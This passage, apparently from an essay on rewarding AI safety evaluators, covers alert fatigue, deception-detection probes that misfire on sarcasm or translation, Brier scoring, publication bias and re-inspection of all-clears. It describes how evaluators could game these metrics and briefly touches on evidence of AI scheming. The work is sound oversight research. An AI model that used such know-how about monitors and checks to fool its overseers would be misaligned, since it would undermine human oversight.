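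Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts left undecided, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. For example, an analyst who judges 92% of alerts correctly in the first hour and 80% in the sixth shows a fall of 12 percentage points. The evidence that accuracy declines comes largely from interviews, so the decline would be worth measuring. A company whose staff read flagged AI transcripts could measure it by mixing in transcripts for which the correct judgment is already known.

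Tired analysts skim for the alerts the software rates as severe, or switch off whole categories of alert. False alarms thus lead to false reassurance, because a manager who sees few alerts can't tell whether the attacks have stopped or an analyst has switched the alerts off.

Harmless text can set off AI monitors too. Gupta and colleagues tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception, on text that was honest in context. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive.

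Ranking alerts can help. In risk-based alerting, software scores each alert on factors such as how rare it is and how many different rules the same computer has triggered. Analysts work down from the highest score until they run out of time. One organisation reported anecdotally that its false-positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on eight sets of alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. When one real and one false alert were picked at random, the combined score ranked the real one higher 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the severity rating alone.

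An evaluator judged on how well they rank models by danger gains nothing by exaggerating every danger equally. But ranking can't be the only measure, because it doesn't penalize that exaggeration either. An evaluator who gives nine harmless models a 90% chance of being dangerous and the one dangerous model 91% has ranked them perfectly but raised false alarms about nine of them.

### Paying for quiet

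An evaluation team that depends on developers for work can have a financial reason to keep quiet about dangers. Suppose it loses a $200,000 contract whenever it reports a danger and delays a launch, and $1 million of business if somebody later exposes a danger it didn't report. If only one in ten unreported dangers comes to light, reporting a danger costs the team $200,000, while keeping quiet costs it $100,000 on average.

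Politicians can also go unrewarded for preventing harm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with federal spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. One possible reason they give is that voters can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. An evaluator whose early warning led a developer to fix a model would similarly struggle to prove what the warning was worth.

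*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the usual conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In its large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes, and were more inclined to reward candidates for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about preparedness, partly because officials underestimate the public's interest in it and don't publicise what they do.

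The two studies can both be right, since one measured votes for presidents and the other mostly measured opinions, but they suggest different remedies. Better reports won't save an evaluator's budget if funders of AI tests are indifferent to prevention. If funders value prevention but can't see it, regular reports on what the evaluator searched, and how well, might save the budget. The ballot results make this more hopeful explanation plausible.

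Scientists also see value in sharing negative results but often don't publish them. In a 2024 survey of 11,069 researchers, 98% saw some benefit in sharing null results. Of those who had obtained one, 68% had shared it in some form, but only 30% had submitted one to a journal. Many feared for their reputations. Among those who had published one, 72% reported a benefit and 20% a bad consequence, such as worry about how colleagues saw them. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer the survey, so these figures may make the situation look better than it is.

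### Scoring a stated probability

An evaluator who must state a probability can be wrong in either direction, and a good score penalises both. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. Take ten models, one of them dangerous:

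| Stated probability of danger | Penalty for the dangerous model | Total penalty for the other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.01 | 7.29 | 0.73 |
| 10% for all ten | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% for all ten | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% for the dangerous one, 5% for the rest | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

The evaluator who always raises the alarm does far worse than the others. But the one who calls every model perfectly safe does almost as well as the one who always gives the true average of 10%, and would get a seemingly impressive score of 0.01 if only one model in 100 were dangerous. A funder should therefore compare each evaluator's score with the score from always stating the average. The usual formula is 1 minus the evaluator's score divided by that baseline score. The careful evaluator in the last row then gets 0.93, the one who always says 10% gets zero, and the one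 who calls every model safe gets −0.11.

Honesty is the best strategy under this score. If an evaluator believes the probability is p and states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the probability the evaluator believes and q is the probability they report. The evaluator controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.18 for reporting 5% and 0.32 for reporting 60%.

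Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same evaluator would expect a penalty of 0.32 for honestly reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%. Evaluators would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0% for any suspicion below 50%.

Even the Brier score works only if the evaluator cares more about the score than about the launch. How the funder turns scores into money also matters. If ten evaluators compete and only the one with the lowest (best) score gets a contract, an evaluator may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities, since a sensible forecast seldom comes first. A payment that falls steadily as the score rises avoids this incentive.

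### Where the cost of a miss belongs

Missing a danger is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, so it is tempting to penalise misses more heavily. Suppose a funder multiplies the penalty for dangerous models by 19, the loss ratio of the release committee that was weighing $50 million of safeguards against $1 billion of harm. The evaluator's best statement is then no longer p but

19p / (19p + 1 − p)

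An evaluator who believes the probability of danger is 1% now gets the best expected score by reporting 16%. The committee adds safeguards above 5%, so it would spend $50 million to prevent an expected $10 million of harm. This happens because it has counted the cost of a miss twice, in the evaluator's score and in its own 5% threshold.

If the evaluator states an honest probability, each decision maker can apply its own loss ratio. With a ratio of L, the cut-off for requiring safeguards is 1/(1 + L). A committee and a regulator can therefore accept the same estimate of 3% and still make different decisions. A committee with a ratio of 19 has a cut-off of 5% and would release the model, while a regulator with a ratio of 100 has a cut-off of about 1% and would require safeguards.

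Some people argue that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers who read evidence according to how much the outcome matters will fall into groupthink. Gupta and colleagues take the argument from stakes more seriously, because governments have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that people should act with precaution but describe their uncertainty rigorously. The two are compatible because a regulator that considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm can act on a 3% probability of danger without anyone inflating it to 30%.

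### Six measures and how people would cheat

No single measure covers all of an evaluator's work. These six have different weaknesses, so an evaluator would find it hard to game them all at once.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed | Likely gaming | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net detection | Share of planted dangers detected − share of planted harmless cases flagged | Cases with known answers | Easy cases, leaks | Airports, mostly for detections only; a proposal for AI |
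| Accuracy of probabilities | Brier score | Probabilities written down in advance, and outcomes | Choosing easy questions | Weather forecasting and forecasting contests; a proposal for paying AI evaluators |
| Information gained | log₂(probability given to the truth after the test ÷ probability before) | Both probabilities, and the truth | Exaggerating the initial doubt | A proposal |
| Coverage and freshness | Dangers with a sound, unexpired finding ÷ dangers on the list | A list of dangers, detection rates, expiry dates | A short list, shallow tests | Polio surveillance, in part; a proposal for AI |
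| Publication | Registered tests published on time ÷ registered tests due | A register that the evaluator can't edit | Registering after a first look, vague plans | Medical trials and some AI studies; a general AI safety register is a proposal |
| Overturned all-clears | All-clears overturned ÷ all-clears retested | Retests by another team | Calling everything inconclusive | Audit regulation, in a related form; only occasional reviews in AI |

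**Net detection** is the percentage of dangerous models a test flags minus the percentage of harmless ones it flags. An evaluator who always raises the alarm scores zero, as does one who never does. A test that detects 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones scores 70 points. With only 20 planted cases of each kind, the margin of error is about 22 points, so a funder shouldn't pay a bonus for a small improvement. Nor should a funder count each detection double on the grounds that misses are worse than false alarms. An evaluator who always raises the alarm would then score 100 points, while one who detected 45% of dangerous models with no false alarms would score only 90.

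**Information gained** gives explicit credit for a correct silence. One bit means that the test doubled the probability assigned to the truth. The release committee that started with a 10% suspicion, and used a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, could expect these results:

| Result | How often | Suspicion after the test | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 9% | 50% | +2.32 |
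| False alarm | 9% | 50% | −0.85 |
| Correct silence | 81% | 1.2% | +0.13 |
| Missed danger | 1% | 1.2% | −3.04 |

The test gains 0.21 bits on average. Each correct negative result adds little, but there are so many that together they account for about a third of the positive credit. A funder who counted only alarms would miss this contribution. The measure also strongly discourages claims of absolute certainty, since an evaluator who assigns a 0% probability of danger to a dangerous model loses an infinite number of bits.

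An evaluator could inflate the score by falsely claiming to have started with a 50% suspicion. Lowering that to 1% for a harmless model scores about one bit, while lowering an honest 10% to 1% scores 0.14. Someone other than the evaluator should therefore set the starting probability. Bits also don't measure usefulness. The same test gains 0.51 bits for the committee with a 40% suspicion, even though it is worth nothing to them.

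Measuring **coverage and freshness** rewards searching, as counting non-polio paralysis cases does in the polio programme. If a developer lists 12 dangers, has tested nine and has unexpired findings on six, its coverage is 75% and its fresh coverage is 50%. Quick, weak tests could easily inflate these figures, so a danger should count as covered only if a positive control has shown that the test can detect it. Somebody other than the evaluator should write the list of dangers. The evaluator should name each uncovered danger next to the percentage, because a good average can hide gaps, as it hid the unsearched half of Borno.

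Selective publication can exaggerate how often tests raise alarms, even when each study is honest. Suppose 20 teams test a harmless model and one gets a false alarm. If that team publishes, along with 30% of the others, readers see about one alarm in every seven studies instead of one in 20. Publishing every result would correct this, and a register of planned tests would show readers how many results were still missing.

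*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a register for AI safety, with a venue that guarantees to publish the results, but concludes that it is probably not worth doing. Reviewers would have to filter out incompetent work, because a failed experiment is uninformative if it was done badly. Some results would be too dangerous to publish, and conspicuous gaps in the register might point novices towards them. As a partial answer, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure register and review each plan before the evaluator collects data. The institute could then publish only the number of tests due and the number completed. For a small field, that seems a better first step than a new journal.

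The most direct way to measure false reassurance is to track how often a retest overturns an all-clear, but evaluators could score well by never giving one. A funder should therefore also track the share of tests that end as inconclusive. The retest must use the same model version and conditions as the original claim, or the measure will penalize evaluators for findings that were sound at the time but no longer apply.

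### When nobody learns the truth

Three of the six measures depend on knowing whether a model was really dangerous, and usually nobody finds out. Worse, events such as an attack can show only that a model was dangerous, never that it was safe.

The Brier score is sound, but a funder can still apply it in ways that reward manufactured alarm or false reassurance. Suppose the funder scores only the models known to be dangerous, which leaves one in the example with ten models. The alarmist, who said 90% for every model, then gets a score of 0.01, which is better than the 0.04 of the careful evaluator, who said 80%. Suppose instead that the funder treats every model without an incident as harmless. If the dangerous model happens not to cause an incident, the evaluator who said 0% for every model gets a perfect score, and the careful evaluator gets 0.07.

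Planted cases avoid this problem, at least for dangers that people already know how to create, because whoever plants them knows the answer. But they can teach evaluators the wrong base rate. If half the planted models are dangerous, an alarm from the 90% test means there is a 90% chance that the model is dangerous. In ordinary work, where perhaps 2% of models are dangerous, the same alarm means the chance is only 16%. Planted cases are therefore better for scoring how well evaluators separate dangerous models from harmless ones than for scoring the probabilities they would state in practice.

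A later trial can settle a narrower question, such as whether a model gives uplift above ten percentage points in the laboratory. An evaluator could state the probability of that result and get a Brier score when the trial ends. Forecasters have tried this with the Active Site trial, and most overestimated how many novices would succeed, so such questions can expose experts' errors within months. But the score measures how well the evaluator predicts the trial's result, which is different from the probability of danger. If the trial detects only 60% of real dangers and raises no false alarms, an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of danger should forecast a 12% chance of a positive result. Funders would have to keep the forecast separate from the estimate of danger.

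Re-inspection can work even if nobody ever learns whether the original conclusion was right. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board selects finished audits, including ones with clean opinions, and examines the auditors' files to check whether they had gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. An audit can fail this inspection even if the company's accounts were right.

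The same approach would catch false reassurance about AI models. An inspector of AI evaluations could check whether there were enough trials for the stated upper bound, whether anyone had measured the detection rate, and whether the score was still rising when the token budget ran out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's check of published sample sizes and METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report were both inspections of this kind.

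Inspectors should publish separately how many all-clears lacked support and how many proved wrong. They can publish the first figure now, but the second needs a retest, which will also miss some dangers. Suppose another team retests 40 all-clears and overturns three. If that team is known to detect 60% of missed dangers, the real share of wrong all-clears is probably nearer 12.5% than 7.5%. If the team retests only ten and overturns none, as many as 26% of the all-clears could still be wrong, even if the retest were perfect.

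Audit inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, which helps them find faults but makes the failure rate they report higher than the rate across all audits. A funder who wants to compare evaluators needs a random sample of their files, with perhaps a few high-risk cases counted separately. The funder should draw the sample only after the evaluators have finished, or they will take special care over the files they expect someone to read.

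An evaluator could game an inspection by thoroughly documenting a test that would never have found anything. Planted cases expose that evaluator, while re-inspection exposes one who does well on planted cases but works less carefully on real models. A funder could begin with these two measures, since neither requires waiting for a catastrophe to find out who was right.
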